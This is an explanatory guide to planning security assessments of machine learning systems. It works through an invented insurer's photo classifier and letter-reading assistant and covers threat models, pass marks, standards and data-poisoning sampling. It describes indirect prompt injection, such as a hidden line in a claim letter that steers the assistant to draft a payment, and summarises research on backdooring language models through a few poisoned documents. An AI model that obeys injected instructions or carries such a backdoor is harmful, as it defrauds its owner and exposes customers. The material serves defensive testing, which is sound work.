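# Planning a security assessment of a machine learning system: scope, test sets, adversarial sets, risk controls and staffing

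## What a security assessment plan contains and why it is written first

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Its developers adjust the numerical parameters of a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A security assessment examines whether an attacker can make such a system fail, leak information or act against its owner, and how much access and effort that takes. The people responsible approve an assessment plan before testing starts. The plan specifies what the testers will examine, which attacker they will imitate, which cases they will run, what result is acceptable, which safeguards apply and who does the work. Chinese standards call it an assessment scheme.

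Machine learning systems are open to attacks that ordinary software is not, because they learn statistically from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies these attacks by five things: the type of system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. Because three of the five describe the attacker, the claim that a model is secure has no definite meaning until the plan specifies who might attack it.

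The examples from here on use an invented insurer that runs two models. An image classifier flags damage photos that a claimant seems to have altered, and a language model assistant reads claim letters and can draft payments. The insurer gives its testers 10 days and 4 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for such models. If the chips run day and night, they provide 10 × 24 × 4 = 960 GPU-hours. The insurer reserves 20% of these, 192 hours, for tests that crash or need repeating, which leaves 768 to allocate in the plan.

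### What separates it from an accuracy test and a penetration test

Suppose the classifier judges 98 in 100 ordinary photos correctly. That average describes its performance on the insurer's honest customers quite well. But a fraudster can keep editing a photo and checking whether the insurer queries the claim until one version gets through. The classifier's error rate on ordinary photos matters less to him than the number of edits it takes to find an error. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction, leaving inaccuracy that involves no adversary outside their taxonomy. The insurer still needs to test accuracy on ordinary photos, because a classifier that flagged every photo would stop every fraud but be useless. A plan therefore pairs an adversarial set (cases that testers build to make the system fail) with a test set of ordinary cases.

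In a penetration test, testers try to break into computers, networks and accounts. They might find a weak password or an unpatched server, which an engineer can then fix. A machine learning system can fail without any such flaw. A claimant could send a letter through the insurer's portal, as every other customer does, and its wording might still lead the assistant to draft a payment that nobody owes. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same letter may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The testers therefore have to report a success rate instead of the list of flaws that a penetration test produces.

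The two kinds of test overlap, and standards bodies disagree about which standard should cover the overlap. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025), a specification for assessing the security of AI algorithms, includes a penetration test of the environment in which a classifier runs. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, leaves the conventional security of the infrastructure to other standards. An insurer that used only the European draft would have to arrange its penetration test separately, and its plan should name the team responsible. Otherwise, each team may assume that the other is doing the test.

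### Five attacks a planner has to know

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a model already in use gives a wrong answer. The best-known tool is the adversarial example, an input with a small disturbance that is likely to cause an error. The Sichuan standard limits the term to changes that people can hardly see and excludes obvious tampering. This definition suits laboratory work on images but fits the insurer's needs poorly, because a fraudster may first try photographing the altered picture on a screen, which can leave visible glare. A plan that copied the definition word for word could leave out the easiest attack.

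Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something false. If the model goes wrong only on inputs that carry a mark the attacker chose, the attack is called a backdoor. If the insurer retrains its classifier on settled claims, every forged photo that once got through enters the training data labelled as genuine. CEN-CENELEC treats model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the developer builds on, as a separate attack. An insurer that builds its assistant on somebody else's language model is exposed to this too.

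In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a second model on the pairs. The copy has some value of its own, but the insurer's greater worry is that a fraudster can try a thousand edits on it without submitting a single claim. The Sichuan formula defines the degree of theft as the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. This share can mislead when a classifier has only two possible answers. If the insurer's model passes 95 photos in 100 as genuine, a "copy" that always answers "genuine" agrees with it on 95% of them. Anyone who plans to use the measure therefore has to record that baseline beside it.

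Attackers can also infer information about the training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in it, reconstruction recovers parts of the records, and property inference recovers facts about the data as a whole. If the insurer has tuned its assistant on old claim letters, some of them about injuries, even the fact that a named person's letter was among them may be confidential.

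A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model follows as an instruction. The attacker can type the text to the model, which is direct injection, or leave it in a document that the model will later read on someone else's behalf, which is indirect injection. For example, a claim letter might contain a line in white type telling the model to draft a payment to a new account. This injection is expensive because the model can draft payments. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect injection under harms to availability, integrity and privacy, so such letters might also stall the assistant or make it reveal another customer's details.

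No single catalogue is enough to plan from. The index of that taxonomy lists model extraction under predictive systems, such as the classifier, but not under generative ones, such as the assistant. The Sichuan association measures model theft for both.

### The parts of a plan

The table lists what a plan settles and the trouble that follows when a team puts each decision off until testing is under way.

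| Part | What it settles | If the decision waits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that the results will inform | Testers deliver findings that bear on nobody's decision |
| Scope | Assets, versions and interfaces to examine; exclusions, each with its reason | A developer updates the assistant on day 4, and one figure mixes two versions |
| Threat model | Who attacks, what they want, know and can do | Testers use whatever access they happen to have, which may be far more or far less than a fraudster's |
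| Test set and adversarial set | The ordinary cases, the attack cases and the procedure that generates them | Testers drop attacks that fail and multiply those that work, or the reverse |
| Attack budget | Queries, attempts, computation and input change allowed for each case | One tester tries five times and another fifty, and nobody can compare their rates |
| Grader and counting rules | Who decides that an attack succeeded, and how to treat odd cases | People settle borderline cases with the running total in view |
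| Pass mark | The result that separates acceptable from unacceptable | The result itself sets the standard |
| Rules of engagement and stop rules | What testers may touch, and when they must halt | A test letter produces a real payment and nobody knows who may stop the run |
| Schedule and computing | Hours for each test, and the reserve | The first attack eats the 768 hours and the last risk goes untested |
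| Staff and approval | Who tests, who grades, who signs | The developers grade their own model because they are the ones free that week |

The pass mark should be set before testing, so that the result can't influence it. Suppose the testers send the assistant 200 letters with injected instructions and it drafts an improper payment for 14 of them, an attack success rate of 7%. If no limit has been set, a manager who wants to launch can argue that 10% is tolerable because a clerk approves every payment. A manager who doesn't want to launch can argue for 5% because clerks get tired. Both arguments are reasonable, but the test result can't settle the disagreement because each manager knew it before choosing a limit. Had they agreed on 5% beforehand, the assistant would have failed, and anyone who still wanted to launch it would have had to overrule the limit openly.

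Fixing only the pass mark is not enough, because less obvious choices can change the attack success rate just as much. If someone discards 40 of the letters as unrealistic after seeing the results, and 10 of the 14 successes were among them, the rate drops to 4 in 160, or 2.5%. If the attacker may try each letter five times, and each try has an independent 7% chance, the rate rises to 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. Tries with the same letter are seldom independent, so the true rate would probably be lower, though still well above 7%. The Sichuan standard defines the attack success rate as successful samples divided by all attack samples, without mentioning attempts per sample, so two teams could follow it and report 7% and 30% for the same assistant. The average number of queries needed for a success is a separate indicator in the standard.

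It is sensible to settle counting rules early because they can change the assessment's result. 四川省网络空间安全协会 sets them out in a binding annex. Testers cut an over-long input to the maximum length. If the attack still works after the cut, it counts as a success. If the verdict differs before and after the cut, the attack does not count and the testers log it. They also exclude network timeouts from the refusal rate, the share of inputs that a generative model declines to answer. Claim letters can be long, so an instruction on the last page may be cut before it reaches the assistant. The annex removes such a letter from the successes but not from the total, so a set full of long letters would make the assistant look safer than it is.

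Weights raise the same difficulty. The Sichuan association has assessors combine the indicators into a weighted sum, which determines the security level. In its worked example, five experts settled on equal weights for refusal rate and model theft after three rounds of structured polling, and scores of 96 and 95 gave 95.5. The weights hardly mattered there because the scores were almost equal. With scores of 96 and 40, equal weights would give 68, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 90.4. The association asks for a reasonable basis for the weights but doesn't say when to choose them, and it describes them under analysis, the step after testing.

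Experienced testers object that the worst flaws often turn up when somebody follows a surprise, and that a team working through an approved list may never encounter one. This is a good reason to set aside hours for free exploration, but the assessment still needs a plan, because showing that a system is safe takes different evidence from showing that it has a flaw. If a tester departs from the list and gets the assistant to pay a stranger, the flaw is real even though the test wasn't planned. The plan matters most when the testers find little, because the insurer will then want to conclude that the assistant resists attack, and that conclusion depends entirely on what the testers tried, how often they tried it, and whether they could have counted failures as passes.

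### Where the list comes from

*Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), the Chinese national standard GB/T 42888-2023, gives the clearest official account of the plan as a separate step. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body (SAC) issued it on 6 August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. The standard is recommended, not compulsory. It is meant for organisations that provide machine learning algorithms, and regulators may use it as a reference. Clause 7 sets out the assessment process under six headings: requirements for the process, preparation, assessment scheme, implementation, results and report. Another English translation of the contents calls the third heading "Evaluation Plan". In that version the clause starts on page 11 and the next starts on page 12, so it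 is short. The headings place the plan after preparation and before any test, but they do not specify what it must contain.

Those headings come from the final text. An earlier draft had a different title, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (Shangguan, Hu and colleagues, 2021), and was completed on 27 July 2021. Tsinghua University, Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were among the drafting organisations. The responsible committee took comments from 4 August to 2 October 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*. The final version came nearly two years later, so a clause in the draft is weak evidence for what the standard in force requires.

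More of the list's content comes from the Sichuan association's specification, T/CSAS 0030-2025, which was issued on 28 November 2025 and took effect on 29 December. It is a group standard, the Chinese term for a standard issued by an association rather than the state. In a drafting note, 四川省网络空间安全协会 (2025) reported that the drafters had kept the specification consistent with the national standard, but the specification has no separate clause for a scheme. Assessors first settle the purpose, scope, timetable and team, then design the steps, choose the methods and set the conditions for ending the work. In preparation, they confirm the algorithms and indicators, name a leader and divide the duties, check the data for quality and privacy, and build the test environment. If a serious problem arises midway, they are to adjust the scheme or stop.

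These steps cover about half of the table. They do not require assessors to write down exclusions, to choose between an attacker with full access to the model and one who sees only its answers (the association describes a test procedure for each), or to set a pass mark before the first result. They also do not require anyone to approve the team's decisions. A team could complete the steps through discussion alone and have no written record to compare with what it later did.

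Two of the missing parts appear in a European draft standard from CEN-CENELEC, whose clause on testing has headings for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and for acceptance criteria. The clause also has a heading for the events in a system's life that call for testing. The draft is meant to support the cybersecurity article of the EU's AI Act and covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, though others may use it. It went to the national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and a mid-2026 catalogue entry listed publication for 12 January 2027. Compliance with a standard creates a presumption that a product meets the law only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. An insurer writing its plan now can borrow the headings, but it should record which draft it used and expect the wording to change.

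Official sources give less support to the attack budget, to the counting rules beyond the few in the Sichuan annex, and to setting the pass mark before the results are in. The case for these rests on the arithmetic of the 200 letters.

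## Choosing the attacker, the risks to test and the pass marks

A pass mark makes sense only for a particular attacker, and which attackers matter depends on what the owner could lose. The planner therefore starts with the harm, then defines the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and attack budget. The planner then ranks the resulting risks and sets a metric and a pass mark for each one worth testing. A team that starts from a catalogue of attacks instead can use its 768 GPU-hours testing attacks that no one would have reason to try against an insurer.

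### From a harm to an attacker

It helps to state the harm in the owner's terms, such as "the insurer pays for damage that never happened". A manager can say how much of that loss is tolerable. "The classifier makes an error" is too vague, because some errors cost the insurer nothing.

The attacker's goal is whatever he needs from the model to cause that harm. The claimant with an altered photo needs the classifier to pass it as genuine, and he gains nothing if it flags somebody else's honest photo. The planner can use a published list of goals to check for any he forgot. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre links seven classes of attack to eight goals, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. One of the goals is wasting resources, which might remind the insurer that somebody could send letters written to keep the assistant busy.

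The rest of the threat model for the photo could look like this. The claimant knows that the insurer checks photos but knows nothing about the classifier. He sees whether the insurer pays or queries his claim, but not the classifier's confidence. The portal lets him replace a photo twice before an employee takes over, so he has three submissions. At home he can make as many edits as he likes, with any software he can download. The damage has to convince a loss adjuster, but the edits needn't be invisible.

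The claimant who hides instructions in a letter wants the assistant to draft a payment to his account. He may guess roughly what the assistant's instructions say, but he never sees the drafts and learns that he has succeeded only when the money arrives. The portal accepts five letters per claim, so he has at most five attempts on each. A clerk still has to approve the payment. The planner records the clerk as a separate safeguard and counts an improper draft as a successful attack even if the clerk rejects it, because an alert clerk could otherwise hide the assistant's weaknesses.

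The testers can also imitate someone who has the classifier's parameters, such as a dishonest employee. Parameters do leak, and testers with full access find weaknesses much faster than testers with three submissions. But a classifier that fails against such an insider may still be good enough against ordinary claimants, so a plan that includes both attackers needs a separate pass mark for each and must never pool their results.

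### Ranking the risks

The simplest published method is a table of ratings. Microsoft suggests that security architects, machine learning engineers and testers who imitate attackers fill one in together. It offers a starting version that rates five attacks by likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation. Microsoft rates extraction and evasion as likely and easy, with a low impact for extraction and a medium one for evasion. It rates poisoning as unlikely and difficult but very damaging. Inference is medium on all three measures. Inversion (recovering training data from the model) is medium for likelihood and ease, but high for impact.

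A team can complete such a table in an afternoon, but the insurer would have to change this one. It has no row for prompt injection, the insurer's most expensive risk. Its low impact rating for extraction is also doubtful, because a fraudster could practise on a copied classifier. The accompanying severity levels overlap, so a model that handles sensitive personal data fits both "critical" and "high".

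Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, replace the ratings with a calculation. Somebody who knows the system answers a questionnaire about it with one named attacker in mind, and the answers become numbers between 0 and 1. For each attack, the method multiplies the answers for all the conditions that the attack needs. It then rescales the products logarithmically, so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. Multiplying this feasibility by the success rate that published papers report for similar attacks gives a likelihood. There is one likelihood for digital attacks and another for physical ones, and they combine as

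L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).

The risk score is 10 × L × impact, where L is the combined likelihood of the attacks. Suppose that editing the photo file has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.6, while photographing an altered print has 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying feasibility by success rate gives likelihoods of 0.48 and 0.15, which combine to 1 − (1 − 0.48) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.558. With an impact of 0.7, the altered photo scores 3.9 out of 10.

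If the attacker sees only the model's decisions, as both of the insurer's claimants do, the method gives a score of zero to attacks that need the model's parameters or confidence scores. The claimants can still vary the input and watch the outcome, or practise on a substitute model. These two approaches ranked first and second, with scores of 5.984 and 5.593, when Shapira and colleagues assessed a system that scores product reviews for an online marketplace. Their attacker posed as a buyer, whose position is much like a claimant's.

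The evidence that such a ranking is accurate is limited. Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems, and three specialists rated its accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. The specialists were shown the rankings before judging them, so they may have accepted a plausible list that they wouldn't have written themselves. Nobody compared the rankings with real attacks. The success rates come from papers that a language model read, and a manual check of 50 records put its accuracy at 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so the estimate for the photo probably rests on more evidence than the one for the letter. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, which would push the rates up.

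The printed impact formula multiplies together one minus the severity of each harm, so a single harm of severity 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, although the accompanying text describes a score that rises with severity. Presumably the intended formula is one minus that product, and anyone who copies the printed version will rank the worst attacks last. The rescaling also makes scores hard to compare across systems. The most feasible attack on each list gets 1 however hard it is, so a score of 6 for the classifier and a score of 6 for the assistant may stand for different risks. This makes it risky to merge the lists of several models by score, as Shapira and colleagues suggest. Their specialists also asked for a question about the number of queries, which is important for attack budgets like the insurer's.

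Another approach is to rate an attack by the effort and resources it requires. Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, calculates attack potential by adding up points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) lists the ranges for four of them. Time adds from 1 point (under a week) to 19 (over six months), expertise up to 8, knowledge up to 11 and opportunity up to 10. An amateur who needs a few days, public information and unlimited access scores 1 point before equipment is counted.

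The total places an attack in a band from Basic to Beyond High, and the level of the evaluation determines which bands the evaluators have to consider. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body, gives the example of an evaluation against Basic attackers, in which the evaluators ignore attacks that need Moderate potential or more but report any remaining vulnerability in the band between Basic and Moderate. The insurer could likewise report attacks that succeed just outside the budget, such as a photo that gets through on the fourth submission.

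The proposed standard ISO/IEC 25959 would adapt these points to deep learning, mainly for image recognition. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* says evaluators want this because they are supposed to search published research for possible attacks, and about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A table that uses those papers' terms, such as GPU time, minimum number of queries and how visible the change is, would let evaluators rule out attacks that the attacker they have in mind could not carry out.

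BSI's page illustrates this with three levels of risk. Where the risk is low, evaluators would focus on attackers who know almost nothing about the model. For an automated checkout, where a customer might stick a patch on an expensive item, they would focus on physical attacks and spend little time on digital ones. For autonomous driving, they would assume an attacker who knows everything, including the defences. The checkout advice doesn't apply to the insurer's classifier, even though the checkout is the most similar example. The shop's camera takes the picture at the checkout, but a claimant uploads the file himself, so his digital edits can reach the classifier directly.

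Planners cannot use the new table yet. DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* gives the project's start date as 18 September 2025, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026) shows that it was a working draft in March 2026. The same committee's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) asked for an updated draft by 12 June and comments by 31 July. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract for a project editor's talk on 1 October, described the attack scenarios as still in development and said that trying the scores on a model product might be a later project. For now, planners can use the five factors but have to choose the points themselves.

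### The Sichuan levels and thresholds

Ranking tells the insurer what to test. For the next step, metrics and pass marks, the most detailed published scheme is the Sichuan standard from the previous section, 四川省网络空间安全协会's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025). It has four levels. Basic is for low-risk uses, standard for medium risk, enhanced for high-risk uses such as those involving sensitive information, and strict for cases such as national security. The insurer would probably aim for enhanced. The association gives these example thresholds:

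| Measure | Basic | Standard | Enhanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (classifiers) | > 30% | ≤ 30% | ≤ 10% | ≤ 5% |
| Refusal rate (generative models) | < 30% | ≥ 30% | ≥ 90% | ≥ 95% |
| Degree of model theft (both) | > 30% | ≤ 30% | ≤ 10% | ≤ 5% |
| Average queries per successful attack (both) | < 5 | ≥ 5 | ≥ 10 | ≥ 30 |

Users are meant to set their own thresholds based on their needs or expert knowledge. This is sensible, because the drafting note that 四川省网络空间安全协会 published with the April 2025 draft reports no experiments that could have produced the figures.

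The standard's worked example concerns a text-generating model that refused 96% of questions asking for prohibited content. The assessors trained a substitute on the model's answers and measured theft at 5%, which they scored as 100 − 5 = 95. Weighting the two scores equally gives a total of 95.5. The bands for the total are 25 points wide, with strict starting at 75, so the model was strict on both measures and overall.

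### Trying other results

Less convenient results, with the same equal weights and the same bands, come out like this:

| Refusal rate | Theft | Levels on the two measures | Total | Level of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | Standard, strict | 75 | Strict |
| 0% | 0% | Basic, strict | 50 | Enhanced |
| 90% | 10% | Enhanced, enhanced | 90 | Strict |
| 30% | 30% | Standard, standard | 50 | Enhanced |

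The model in the first row answers half of the prohibited questions and still reaches the highest level, because nobody could copy it. In the second row, a model that refuses nothing counts as enhanced. In both cases, a good score on one measure offsets a bad score on the other. In the last two rows, the two measures agree, but the total still comes out a level higher because its bands are more generous than the thresholds for the separate measures. The main text of the standard prescribes the weighted sum but not the total needed for each level. The bands appear only in a worked example in a non-binding annex, so a cautious team could set stricter ones and report the lowest level on any measure alongside the total.

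The theft measure has a worse defect. Its formula counts how often the copy and the original agree. If the original has two classes, a "copy" that tosses a fair coin will agree with it about half the time, far above the 5% ceiling, even though nothing has been stolen. A copy that agreed on only 5% of inputs would be excellent, because the thief could reverse every answer and match the original 95% of the time. The standard's written definition of theft, the difference in performance between copy and original, doesn't solve the problem. A nearly perfect copy would score close to zero, and the stolen model would be rated at the strict level. The ceiling is more plausible for a model that writes free text, where two answers seldom match by chance, but then the result depends on how the assessors measure similarity.

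A planner could correct for chance by dividing the copy's improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible. If always answering "genuine" agrees with the insurer's classifier on 95% of photos and a trained copy agrees on 97%, the corrected figure is (97 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 40%. Measuring what the fraudster gains is better still. The testers can practise editing photos against the copy, submit the edited photos to the original, and count how many get through.

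The query thresholds of 5, 10 and 30 are low for attacks on image classifiers. In published research, attacks that use only the final decision commonly need hundreds or thousands of queries per image, so a classifier with no special defence could reach the strict level against them. Attacks that also use confidence scores can need far fewer. In practice, though, 30 queries can be far more than an attacker gets, for example when a portal stops a claimant after three submissions.

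The average number of queries can also mislead. Suppose nine altered photos get through on the second query and the tenth takes 400. The average is (9 × 2 + 400) / 10 = 41.8, which is strict, even though nine of the ten photos needed only two queries. And since the average covers only successful attacks, a team that stops after 25 queries per photo can never report an average of 30, however strong the classifier is. Measuring the share of photos that get through within a fixed number of queries avoids both problems.

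The insurer's assistant should ignore any instruction hidden in a letter and process the claim, so refusal is the wrong measure for it. An assistant that refused 96% of its post would score very well on refusal but be useless. The Sichuan association tells assessors to test generative models for prompt injection, but its example table has no attack success rate for these models, so the insurer has to set that pass mark itself.

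### One score or a pass mark for each risk

A single score has several advantages. A buyer can use it to compare products, and a manager can use it to check whether this year's version beats last year's. To set the weights, people must state how much each risk matters. A single score also makes a sound system less likely to fail by chance. If a sound system faces ten independent pass marks and has a 5% chance of missing each one by accident, it will miss at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

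The argument against averaging is that attackers choose where to attack. A fraudster who can get money out of the assistant doesn't care how hard it is to copy the classifier, so the classifier's strength can't make up for the assistant's weakness. Averaging is reasonable when several measures describe the same harm, but when the harms differ, it is safer to set a separate pass mark for each and require the system to meet them all.

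The insurer can set each pass mark from the loss it is prepared to bear. Suppose it receives 40,000 damage photos a year, of which 400 are altered, and each altered photo that gets through costs €1,500. If they all got through, the loss would be €600,000. If the board will tolerate a loss of €60,000, at most 10% of altered photos can get through, so the pass mark is 10%. The enhanced level in the Sichuan table is also 10%, but that is a coincidence. If each altered photo that got through cost €15,000, the same board would need a pass mark of 1%.

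Letters need a different calculation, because anyone can copy a wording that works. Of the 200 test letters in the previous section, 14 succeeded, and those 14 might work nearly every time. The insurer should worry more about the most successful letter than the average one. If 2,000 claimants copy that letter from a website, and clerks miss one in ten improper payments of €5,000, each percentage point in its success rate costs 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × €5,000 = €10,000. A tolerance of €50,000 therefore gives a pass mark of 5%. The testers have to measure its success rate on new runs, since the letter that did best in the first round may partly have been lucky.

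All these inputs are guesses, and the clerks' miss rate is probably the weakest, because people who rarely see a bad draft stop looking for one. The calculation is still worth doing, since a manager who thinks 5% is too strict now has to say which input is wrong. The insurer's plan might then contain:

| Risk | Attacker and budget | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photo passes as genuine | Claimant who sees only the outcome; 3 submissions | Share of altered photos that get through within the budget | At most 10%, while flagging at most 2% of honest photos |
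| Letter produces an improper draft | Claimant who never sees the drafts; 5 copies of the most successful letter | Share of simulated claims with an improper draft | At most 5%, while handling at least 95% of ordinary letters correctly |
| Fraudsters copy the classifier | Ring that pools 1,000 submissions | Share of photos, edited on the copy, that pass the original first time | At most 10% |
| Assistant reveals another customer's details | Claimant; 5 letters | Confirmed disclosures | None |

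The limits on ordinary photos and letters stop a developer from passing by making the models refuse or flag everything. If a model flagged even 2% of the 39,600 honest photos, the insurer would wrongly suspect 792 customers a year.

On the same assumptions, using four pass marks instead of ten lowers the chance that an adequate system fails at least one by accident from 40% to about 19%. The insurer can still test lower-ranked risks and report the results without a pass mark. Testing more cases reduces the uncertainty in each result. The plan should specify whether the measured rate or the upper end of its confidence interval has to meet the limit. If two versions of the assistant meet every pass mark, a weighted score is a good way to choose between them.

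## Scope: training data and production data

The insurer's testers need honest photos to check whether the classifier flags at most 2% of them. If they take these photos from the classifier's training data, the result will look too good. The plan therefore has to state which data trained each model, which data the system handles now, and how production records get back into training.

### What to list and what evidence to request

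The inventory covers every dataset that has changed a model's parameters. For the classifier, these might be a public image collection that another company used to train the starting model, and 200,000 photos from settled claims, labelled by loss adjusters. The assistant is built on a supplier's language model, which the insurer fine-tuned (trained further) on 20,000 old claim letters, each paired with the correct handling. Every quarter the insurer also trains it on clerks' corrections to its drafts. Teams can easily leave these corrections out of the inventory because people rarely think of them as a dataset.

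For each dataset, the plan records the source, the version, the period it covers, how it was labelled and who can write to it. Loss adjusters, database administrators and a labelling contractor can write to the claim photos, and so can any customer, by filing a claim with photos. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends vetting labellers according to how much harm wrong labels could do. Where vetting is impractical, the owner can split the dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it.

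The testers also need evidence that they can check against the data. 四川省网络空间安全协会 has assessors ask data providers for a statement of who collected the data, and how, when and where. Testers can compare that statement with contracts, access logs and the history of changes. They can also compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. If the developers stored a hash on the day of training, the testers can confirm that they have the same dataset, though not that it was clean that day. NCSC points out that malicious changes are hard to tell from legitimate updates in a dataset that keeps growing. Testers therefore need the dataset's history as well as the latest copy.

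A lineage check should run in both directions. The testers draw 50 photos from the training set and trace each one back to a claim file, a date and the adjuster who labelled it, which can reveal photos that belong to no claim. Then they draw 50 settled claims and look for their photos in the training set, which can reveal that somebody removed photos.

### What each level of access permits

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a method by Smith, Martinez and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, rates training and evaluation data as critical for testing a model's performance and its resistance to attack. Critical means that assessors cannot complete those parts of the work satisfactorily without the data. It rates documentation and access to the developers as only medium, so a plan that offers testers a long interview instead of the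 dataset gives them much less to work with.

| The testers have | Tests they can run | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Attempts to extract records; searches for backdoor triggers that they can guess | Whether an attempt failed because the model is safe or because the record was never there |
| Outputs, probabilities and parameters | Stronger versions of the same tests | Which dataset caused a suspicious behaviour |
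| Documents about the data | Comparison with contracts, dates and logs | Whether the records match the documents |
| The records | Lineage, overlap with the test set, label checks, poisoning checks; with model access, scored inference tests | Whether a particular record caused a particular behaviour |
| The records, training code and enough computing | Retraining without a suspect source; planting marked records in a copy | Much about a base model that is too expensive to retrain |

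The overlap check should compare claim numbers and look for near-copies as well as identical files, because two photos of the same dented door may differ in every pixel. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test photos have a near-copy in the training set. If the classifier is right on 99% of those and 90% of the rest, it will score 91.8% overall, but 90% is the better estimate of its accuracy on new photos.

Overlap between training and test data also distorts security results. If the testers take their injected instructions from a public collection that the supplier used to train the base model, the assistant may resist those instructions but still follow newly worded ones.

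### Looking for poisoned records

One way to look for poisoned records is to read a random sample of the data. If an attacker has poisoned 0.1% of a large dataset, a sample of n records contains at least one poisoned record with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 records and 95% for 3,000.

A poisoned record in the sample helps only if the inspector recognises it. If she recognises a share r of poisoned records, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.001r)ⁿ. At r = 0.1, she has only a 26% chance with 3,000 records. To estimate r, the testers can have a colleague poison 50 records and mix them into the sample. If the inspector finds 20 of them, r is about 0.4, and her chance with 3,000 records is about 70%. This estimate covers only the kinds of poison that the colleague thought of.

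Some kinds of poisoning are hard to detect. The index in Vassilev and colleagues includes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels alone, so an adjuster who rechecked them would find nothing wrong. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack, developed at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, that is triggered by the length of the input. The poisoned examples pair long but ordinary inputs with malicious outputs, and as few as 90 were enough for the attack to work. If 90 of the insurer's 20,000 letters were like this, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one 99% of the time. An inspector who read only the letters would still pass them all, so she should also read the responses paired with them.

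Sampling works far less well on the huge collections used to train language models. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of such a collection, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 scattered poisoned documents. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and some of the smaller models received half or double that amount.

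Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. After training, the researchers gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, or how improbable the text is. Text was already visibly worse at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

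If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.25% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, somebody would have to read about 1.2 million documents, which would take 20,000 hours at one a minute. A sample of 3,000 with no poisoned documents only supports the claim that less than about 0.1% of the collection is poisoned. That could still be nearly 100,000 documents, about 400 times as many as the attack needed.

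The figure of 250 should not become a safety threshold, because it comes from one simple backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that attackers find it harder to get documents into the training set than to write enough of them. The insurer should pay more attention to the fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success, even when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The insurer therefore can't rely on adding more honest letters to offset the poisoned ones.

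*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. The study used models of up to 4 billion parameters, poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. Counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the attacker's command, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. Some attacks worked even with 0.0005% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

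The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Good accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

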